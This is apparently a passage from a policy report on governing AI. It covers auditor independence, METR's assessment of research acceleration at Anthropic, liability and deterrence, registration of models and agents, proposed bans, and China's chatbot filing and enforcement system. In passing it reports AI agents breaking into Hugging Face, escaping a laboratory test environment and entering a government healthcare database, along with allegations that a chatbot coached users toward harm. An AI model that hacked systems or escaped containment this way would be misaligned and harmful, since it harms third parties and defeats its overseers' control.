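This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits and that a regulator can fix them without doing the audits itself. But random assignment, central payment and repeat checks were introduced together, so the evidence doesn't show which of them worked, and a government that adopted only central payment could not count on the same result. The repeat checks also relied on an established way of measuring chimney emissions. Two competent teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can honestly reach different answers, and a supervisor would then struggle to tell a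 corrupt audit from a difficult one.

### Company accounts, aircraft and online platforms

US companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts, but an oversight board now inspects those firms. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work for the company. Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress restricted the other work that auditors could do for companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

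In 2024, the board's inspectors still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39 per cent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Inspectors pick many of the audits because they look risky, so the failure rate across all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, these failures occurred in a profession with a century of practice and settled standards, which AI auditors lack.

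Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG, one of the four, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

Boeing's case is more extreme because its own employees did the checking. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers appoint some of their employees to certify designs on its behalf. These employees have a duty to the regulator, but Boeing pays them and decides their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of those who answered said they perceived undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX. Supporters of outside auditing can fairly reply that their auditors would not be company employees. But Boeing's certifiers also had formal independence, and the regulator was slow to notice how weak that independence was in practice.

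The closest precedent for AI is the EU's Digital Services Act, which since 2023 has required the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) identifies several weak points in the Act's rules. The law bans fees that depend on the result and restricts auditors who also sell related services to the platform, but the platform still picks the auditor and proposes the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. An auditor who thinks those benchmarks need work can still give a verdict of "positive with comments". The auditor may also leave out any part of the platform that is too hard to assess, with an explanation. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will leave out the effects on society that the law was meant to examine.

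They also asked whether a firm such as EY would hesitate to criticise the recommendation systems of Meta or Google. EY audited both companies in the first round of audits, published in late 2024. That does not make its reports wrong, and a smaller specialist, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. But the auditors contributed little to the first big penalty. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any of the audits appeared.

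### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more access to an AI company than most outside assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

A METR team examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The work resembled a level-2 audit in length and access, but covered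 only one question.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

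Inside access affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included.

The assessors also disagreed with the company. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

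The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

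In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. An assessor that a company lets in voluntarily can evidently still publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms, and its tolerance of criticism is weak evidence of how other companies would behave.

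The public, however, cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. These terms were better than those of a lighter review published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that review outright, though it removed nothing.

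British MPs then asked for the full text. On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for it in confidence by 11 December.

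Byrne is right that public supervision does not require publishing trade secrets, only that some public body can read them. Brundage and colleagues would give an oversight body the unredacted reports and let it inspect the audit itself, though only from level 3. No such body had a right to read METR's assessment unredacted, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's account of why the evidence was sensitive.

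### Who shapes the rules

Terzis and colleagues think auditing will become an industry that shapes the standards it applies, which they consider a deeper problem than bias in a particular audit. In their example, William Deloitte and Edwin Waterhouse, whose names survive in two of today's largest accounting firms, helped to write an 1868 British law that required railways to keep accounts in a form their firms specialised in. Both became major railway auditors. The big accounting firms have since supported many laws that require audits, but resisted laws about how to conduct them.

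Nobody has settled what a good algorithm audit contains, which gives the industry more room to shape the standards itself. METR looks for dangerous autonomy in models, while other auditors look for unfairness or unreliability. The methods an auditor and its client agree on one year become the precedent for the next, and outsiders have little say in them. Auditors can also have other commercial ties to AI companies. Terzis and colleagues mention a multibillion-dollar agreement between KPMG and Microsoft that includes AI services.

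The same suspicion applies to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably do the audits, and it recommends that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules. The contributors may well be right, since the people who know most about testing models tend to work at these organisations. Their stake in the outcome is still a reason for someone else to approve the standards, and the proposal would give governments the final say on them.

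Some reformers reply that the problem is who pays the auditors, and that governments can change this. Terzis and colleagues themselves describe a future in which non-profits and universities set the methods and do not depend on fees from the companies they audit. METR's unpaid work at Anthropic is a small example. A regulator could go further and copy Gujarat by charging every AI company a levy, assigning the auditors itself and paying them from the pool.

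Assigning auditors by lot would remove most of the motive to flatter the client, but also the client's choice of auditor, which drives competition in Hadfield and Clark's plan. As a compromise, auditors could compete for the regulator's approval instead of the client's. The regulator could repeat a sample of each auditor's work and give more assignments to those whose findings it could reproduce. At first, however, only a handful of organisations would be able to audit an advanced model, so a lottery would have few to choose from, and rotating them would lose knowledge that takes months to acquire. The loan tool is a better place to begin, because many firms could learn to audit it and a regulator could repeat the comparison of similar applicants at modest cost.

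Changing who pays auditors would also leave platforms in control of the benchmarks. An honest, centrally paid auditor can still miss harm if it must use the platform's own benchmarks. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the kinds of information every auditor should see, and require auditors to list the documents they requested but did not receive. A regulator needs far fewer people for this than for carrying out the audits itself, but they must understand the systems well enough to know which documents should exist.

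## The view that liability, bans or limits on deployment must do what audits cannot

Even an honest auditor with every relevant document may finish the report after the developer has changed the system. Some critics conclude that no auditing body, public or private, will keep pace with AI, and they favor liability or restrictions instead. Some want courts to make companies pay for the harm their systems do. Others want AI models and agents to be registered, so that a victim or an official can find someone answerable. Others would ban the most dangerous systems or stop companies from developing them.

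### Making companies pay

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) calls criminal liability the simplest route. He favors sensible regulation but doubts that the Trump administration's appointees would supply it. State prosecutors and private plaintiffs can act without them under existing laws. Baker sets extinction aside and imagines more ordinary disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes.

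*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives a more technical reason for relying on liability. Some harms appear only in real use, and no advance check could have predicted them.

In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless. Courts make an exception for "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with explosives, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Under this rule, called strict liability, anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI qualifies because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

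After his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last two objections are plausible. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what strangers do with them, and a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

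### When a penalty deters

A rule deters a company that weighs costs and benefits if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the company is caught and made to pay, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the vendor of the bank's loan tool saves $1 million by skipping its tests for bias. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $1 million ÷ 0.01, or $100 million. At 10 per cent, anything above $10 million is enough. New York City's fines for using an unaudited hiring tool, by contrast, run to $1,500 at most per violation.

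The chance that a harm leads to a payout could plausibly be as low as 1 per cent. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the AI tool, prove the case and collect the money. If the chances of completing these steps in turn are 50, 20, 20 and 50 per cent, the chance of completing all four is 1 per cent.

The formula fails when the company cannot pay. If the vendor's assets are worth $20 million, a fine of $100 million deters it no more than one of $20 million. Its expected loss is at most $200,000, well below the $1 million it saves. No fine will deter this vendor unless its chance of being caught is above 5 per cent. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds it acute among companies that sell AI legal advice, many of them young and short of money. Baker would add prison sentences, which do not depend on a company's assets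 but require prosecutors to meet a higher standard of proof.

A second difficulty is tracing harms to whoever caused them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that victims may struggle to connect a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. If the loan tool wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank can blame the vendor's instructions, and the vendor can blame the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and expect AI agents to make it worse. Even a developer may not know what its own system did. According to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week afterwards, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

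Victims may also lose too little to sue. If a lending tool overcharges 200,000 borrowers by $40 each, the bank gains $8 million, but no borrower will hire a lawyer over $40, and most will never know they were overcharged. A class action, which covers everyone affected in one case, can help. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. US copyright law sets minimum damages per work, so the authors did not have to prove their individual losses. They could also identify the books involved, whereas a borrower cannot see what the bank charged anyone else.

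The formula fails most badly for catastrophes. A company worth $500 billion might run a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and liability gives it reason to spend only a twentieth of what the risk would justify. Insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance also did not fully cover the copyright settlement.

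As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The company would then pay for the large risk while it still has the money. But judges and juries would have to estimate how likely an accident was to become a catastrophe, and AI experts disagree widely about such odds.

### The law in Europe and the United States

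The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The agent incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the makers of exploding phone chargers and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. The Commission defended its decision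 to withdraw, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

Kokalari's reply leaves out compensation. Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to the people or firms an AI system has harmed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, raises the same problem in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). He describes members' concern that nobody fully protects European businesses from AI companies' experiments.

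Other EU rules fill part of this gap. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, consumers have been able to claim for damage from defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024. The new version covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove. But the rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant the loan tool wrongly turned down has suffered none of these and would have to rely on discrimination or consumer law.

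US states have moved faster than Congress. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these models share human values. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI said after Florida's filing that it had paused training of its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The summer's incidents had given it other reasons to pause, so this is weak evidence that the lawsuit worked.

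OpenAI also faces a suit over its agents' attacks. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Senators from both parties want to settle the question by making the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

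### Registering models and agents

A victim who wants to sue must be able to identify and locate the defendant. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments have neglected this basic step. Hadfield, who helped devise regulatory markets, proposes a registration system that any later form of regulation could build on.

Hadfield's first register would list the most advanced models. Before offering one in a country, a developer would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data it used, where the data came from, what tests it ran and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test or review to be registered. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered or face penalties, just as employers must check that a new employee has permission to work. Thousands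 of customers would do much of the enforcement. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and customers would have to stop using the model, perhaps within hours if their software checked the register at every use.

The second register would cover AI agents. If an agent orders stock and never pays for it, the supplier may have no idea who set the agent running. A public registration would link the agent to a person or company responsible for it, much as a company's registration names someone to receive legal papers. Revoking the registration would cut the agent off from law-abiding customers and suppliers.

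Hadfield also expects that agents may eventually need to sue and be sued in their own name, as companies do. That would be a large change, because courts now treat an AI system like a dog, as an object that can cause harm but cannot bear responsibility for it, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). An agent that was legally a person but owned nothing could not pay a court judgment, so its owner could keep the profits and leave the debts with the software. Hadfield would therefore require such agents to hold assets or insurance.

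Registration works best for businesses that want to trade openly. Criminals running a downloaded model will not register it, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory's test environment, as OpenAI's did, would not necessarily have a valid registration. Officials would also have to decide what counts as one agent when a company can start a thousand copies in a minute and delete them an hour later. A register contains only what developers report. Hadfield would punish incomplete or fraudulent entries, but someone must first find them by comparing the register with the models.

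### Bans and limits on use

A ban on a particular use can be fairly easy to check. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to its press release *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban* (2026). An inspector who finds such an app on sale need not measure how accurate or fair it is. In a resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, the Parliament also said that AI should not lead to purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). That limit is harder to check, because a minister can formally approve whatever the AI recommends.

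The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further than the three regulatory bills before Congress. It would ban anyone from building or using superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written rules and review procedures. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

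Sanders wants to ban artificial superintelligence because he thinks a system smarter than people could act outside their control. Some employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

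Under this definition, a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers today's best models, because they already match or beat most people at many kinds of intellectual work. A narrower definition would require officials to measure how capable a model is, which is among the hardest tasks an auditor faces. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. The ban therefore needs its own auditing body, with more to do than Europe's AI Office.

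On 12 November, without waiting for Congress, four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's law against unfair business practices and argues that the companies do not understand their own systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. It cites attacks by AI agents, including one that got into an Australian government healthcare database, and the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

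The plaintiffs have a hard case to make. California's law requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property, and an executive's forecast of disaster does not prove an unlawful business practice today. A judge may also hesitate to decide national technology policy under a state consumer law. OpenAI answered Florida by saying it wants safety standards for the whole industry and "not just one company", and that argument applies here too. An order against five American developers would leave Chinese ones free to continue. President Trump has opposed tighter regulation partly because he fears falling behind China. Sanders and Casar would respond with international agreements and export controls, which depend on other governments' cooperation.

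Neither the bill nor the lawsuit would do much about the bank's loan tool, because the existing model would stay in use with whatever bias it has. Companies also take a legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down. AI users have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

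### Who gathers the evidence

Defenders of auditing reply that all these remedies still require someone to find out what an AI system did. In a lawsuit, the lawyers and their expert witnesses do that work. They can have strong legal powers to obtain documents, but they need the same logs and model versions as an auditor. They often need them years later, when the developer may have replaced the model several times.

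If governments make insurance compulsory, much of the work of overseeing companies passes to insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that liability operates in practice through insurance. An insurer that charges careless companies more can act as a kind of regulator, but only if it can tell which ones are careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance settles who pays, not who is responsible, and that insured companies may take less care unless their liability depends on verified precautions. Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance in the US.

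Bans shift the work of oversight from auditors to police, prosecutors and border officials. Officials enforcing export controls can track chips, which are physical goods, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy across a border in minutes. To enforce a ban on foreign models, officials would have to work out which model a website or a company's software is running.

The reply is sound, but moving the burden can also reduce it. A court examines only the systems that someone complains about, which costs far less than inspecting every lender but misses harm that no one has noticed. The law can also make the company produce the evidence. If a bank loses automatically when it cannot show how its tool reached a decision, it has a reason to keep good logs and to pay for an audit before anyone sues. Under the deterrence formula, an audit that raises the vendor's chance of being caught from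 1 to 10 per cent also cuts the necessary penalty from $100 million to $10 million. A vendor with only $20 million can ignore the larger penalty because it could never pay it in full, but it has to take the smaller one seriously.

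## The view that a strong central state can register and police AI: China

In China, a company must let officials test a chatbot before offering it to the public, whereas a court can punish an AI company only after someone has brought a case. Chinese officials can also fine the company or close the service later. Supporters of this kind of central command think it gets around the staff shortages that hold back regulators elsewhere, because the state doesn't need an inspector for every product if it can make the owners of app stores and social networks inspect them. When a problem seems urgent, the state can also order every province to work on it at once.

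The main agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which works through provincial offices. Its figures for 2026 are good evidence that such a system can reach thousands of products, but much weaker evidence that those products are safe.

### The official argument

Chinese party writers present their country's approach as a middle way between Europe and the United States. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a commentary on who should take the blame. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) argued that the EU regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the US leaves AI to the market and neglects safety. Zhong treated the breach as proof of the criticism of the US. Zhong proposed combining laws, technical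 monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, with clear limits on what an AI agent may decide and records of what it did.

The breach is a weak example, though, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and China's filing procedure applies when a company offers a service to the public. A Chinese laboratory running the same test would not have had to file the model first.

*Qiushi* returned to the subject in much stronger language in its issue of 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. The essay describes AI as a moving target whose abilities traditional assessments can't predict. Qing proposes, among other measures, using AI itself for monitoring,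 safety testing and emergency response, so that governments find and contain dangers sooner.

The essay also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation. But it is about international cooperation, and Qing concedes that no single country's controls can cope with risks that spread across borders so quickly. Even a government that could police every AI service at home would be exposed to flaws in models built elsewhere. Qing mentions that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026 and that incompatible disclosure rules delayed the response.

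Despite its central control, China still has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. In its 2026 legislative plan, published in May, the government promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. The legislature was more cautious, listing AI in its plan among the projects to draft now and consider when circumstances allow, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

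On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, repeated the promise of faster legislation and said the new laws would include safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Companies would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. In return they would get transition periods and "sandboxes", where they could test products under relaxed rules, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

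Until such a law passes, the regulator relies on narrower rules, chiefly the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Supporters can call this an advantage, because officials can change a procedure without waiting for a legislature. But it also leaves companies uncertain. Chinese lawyers interviewed in 2024 said a company might not be able to predict how the process would go from another company's experience, or from its own three months earlier.

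### How a filing works

China began its registration system in March 2022 by requiring filings for recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and videos people see online. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the public entries contained almost no useful information. For example, the social network Weibo explained its list of popular searches as a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient", a formula that an outsider could almost have guessed.

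Officials received more information than the public did. Under the registry's user manual, companies had to name every data set used in training, give its source, state whether the algorithm handled personal information and upload a security self-assessment. They apparently did not have to hand over their code. Sheehan and Du saw the registry as a base to which the regulator could add requirements once it knew what to ask for. They recalled that China's early attempts to control the internet had also looked clumsy, until officials gradually learned enough to make them work.

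The further demands came with generative AI. The duty to file covers services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilisation", which in practice means nearly any chatbot or image generator open to the public. The fullest account of the procedure comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Some details have probably changed since. For a company launching a public chatbot, the steps were roughly these:

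1. The company enters the chatbot in the older algorithm registry, which is largely a formality.
2. It assesses its own service and writes up the result. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts. Officials try out the chatbot, or outside agencies do it for them, as some lawyers said. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.
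4. The application goes to the CAC in Beijing. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices make their own judgement or just forward the papers, and the practice may differ between provinces.
5. The province announces the successful filing, and the CAC adds it to a national list.

No official document explains what the testers look for in step 3. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to look first at whether the chatbot says things the authorities consider unacceptable. The 2023 rules require its output to reflect "core socialist values".

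A product that only calls a model already on the list faces a lighter requirement, registration with the local office instead of the national filing. A travel company would register this way if it added an assistant that sends customers' questions to a filed model. Both kinds of product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

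This division saves work because one thorough check of a model can serve many products, which is also why Brundage and colleagues would begin with model developers. The travel company's own instructions and data can still make a well-behaved model give bad answers, and the lighter registration may not detect this problem. Brundage and colleagues accept the same weakness in their approach.

The lists have grown quickly. China had 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025, including 446 services and 330 applications added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The later totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), the business outlet Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the CAC's November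 notice.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of filed services rose by two-thirds in ten months, and the number of registered applications more than doubled. Local offices registered 46 applications in January and February and 224 in September and October. The enforcement campaign that began in April may explain some of that rise, because it made operating without a number riskier, though companies were also launching more products.

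### Registration or licensing

Scholars disagree about whether this procedure lets the state decide which AI services may operate or only keep a list of them. Angela Huyue Zhang has written, citing lawyers, that many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence to launch. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the 2022 study of the registry with Du, thinks officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

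One way to settle the matter is to ask whether a company can launch a product without the regulator's agreement. Under the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms it could, because it had until ten working days after launch to file. For public chatbots, however, Bit Wise found it clear that officials get access before release and can keep a product offline if they are dissatisfied, so Sheehan's argument is stronger for these services. Zhang's description may fit the lighter local registration, but the CAC does not publish how often local offices reject applications.

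It also doesn't publish failed filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company whose model falls short can adjust it and try again. A company could repeat this process for a long time without ever receiving a formal refusal that it could challenge. In a licensing system with written decisions, outsiders could at least count the refusals and read the reasons.

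Outsiders have made little progress in estimating the number. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had been successfully filed. Officials had not necessarily blocked the rest. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to release them.

Testing each service before release also requires staff. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a thorough review for high-risk models only. The list then held at most 190 services, and it now holds more than six times as many. The regulator must either have found many more testers or be spending less time on each service. Officials may also lack the necessary skill. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting where employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their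 algorithms to CAC officials. That was in the registry's early days, and the officials have had several years of practice since.

### The 2026 campaign

Filing covers only companies that come forward. For the others, the CAC runs campaigns in which it names a set of violations and every provincial office pursues them for a few months. Every year it has run campaigns to clean up the internet under the name Qinglang, roughly "clear and bright". In April 2026 it began one aimed at AI applications and opened a special channel for complaints from the public.

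The CAC published results for the first phase in July, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), and for the second in September, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). All the figures are the CAC's own.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data, missing labels on AI-made content | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
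| AI products | Over 14,000 websites, apps and agents | Over 2,400 websites, apps and similar |
| Items of content | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Other | Over 1,300 AI goods on sale and 9 open-source data sets | None listed |

State media abroad announced that officials had removed the 14,000 products. Wang (2026) says so twice in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, a report for German readers. The Chinese statement uses a vaguer verb for these products, *chuzhi* ("dealt with"). In the same sentence, it uses a different verb, meaning to take off sale, for the 1,300 goods and the nine data sets. Some of the 14,000 products may therefore have stayed online after a warning or a correction.

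Either way, officials acted on these 14,000 products within about three months, far more than the few dozen specialists at Europe's AI Office could attempt. Unlike Europe, China has evidently worked out how to act against AI products in bulk.

The number of violations found depends on how many products officials examined, what share of them broke a rule, and what share of the violations officials noticed. The CAC published none of these figures. A total of 14,000 could mean that officials had barely begun to inspect a market full of violations, having examined 20,000 products of which 70 per cent broke a rule. It could also mean that they had thoroughly searched a fairly clean market, having examined 1.4 million products of which 1 per cent did.

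The number missed is just as uncertain. About 1,600 products escaped if officials caught nine violations in ten, and 126,000 if they caught one in ten. To narrow this range, someone would have to independently test a random sample of products and compare the results with the regulator's, much as the technical staff in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The CAC reported no such check, and its local offices have their own reasons to send large totals to Beijing.

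Comparing the 14,000 with the official lists cannot show how many companies evade filing. The lists held 1,586 services and applications at the end of June, so officials dealt with nearly nine times as many products as had a number. But the 14,000 include agents, and a single platform can host thousands of these, each little more than a character with a name and a paragraph of instructions. They also include products that had a number but broke some other rule.

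The targets changed between the first phase and the second, so the fall from 14,000 products to 2,400 doesn't show that companies were behaving better. Much of the second phase concerned what people did with AI tools. The CAC's examples include accounts that used AI to rework classic novels such as *Journey to the West* into lurid stories, and others that posted invented scenes of disasters and rescues. Closing such an account may protect people who would have believed its posts, but it reveals little about the tool that made the pictures.

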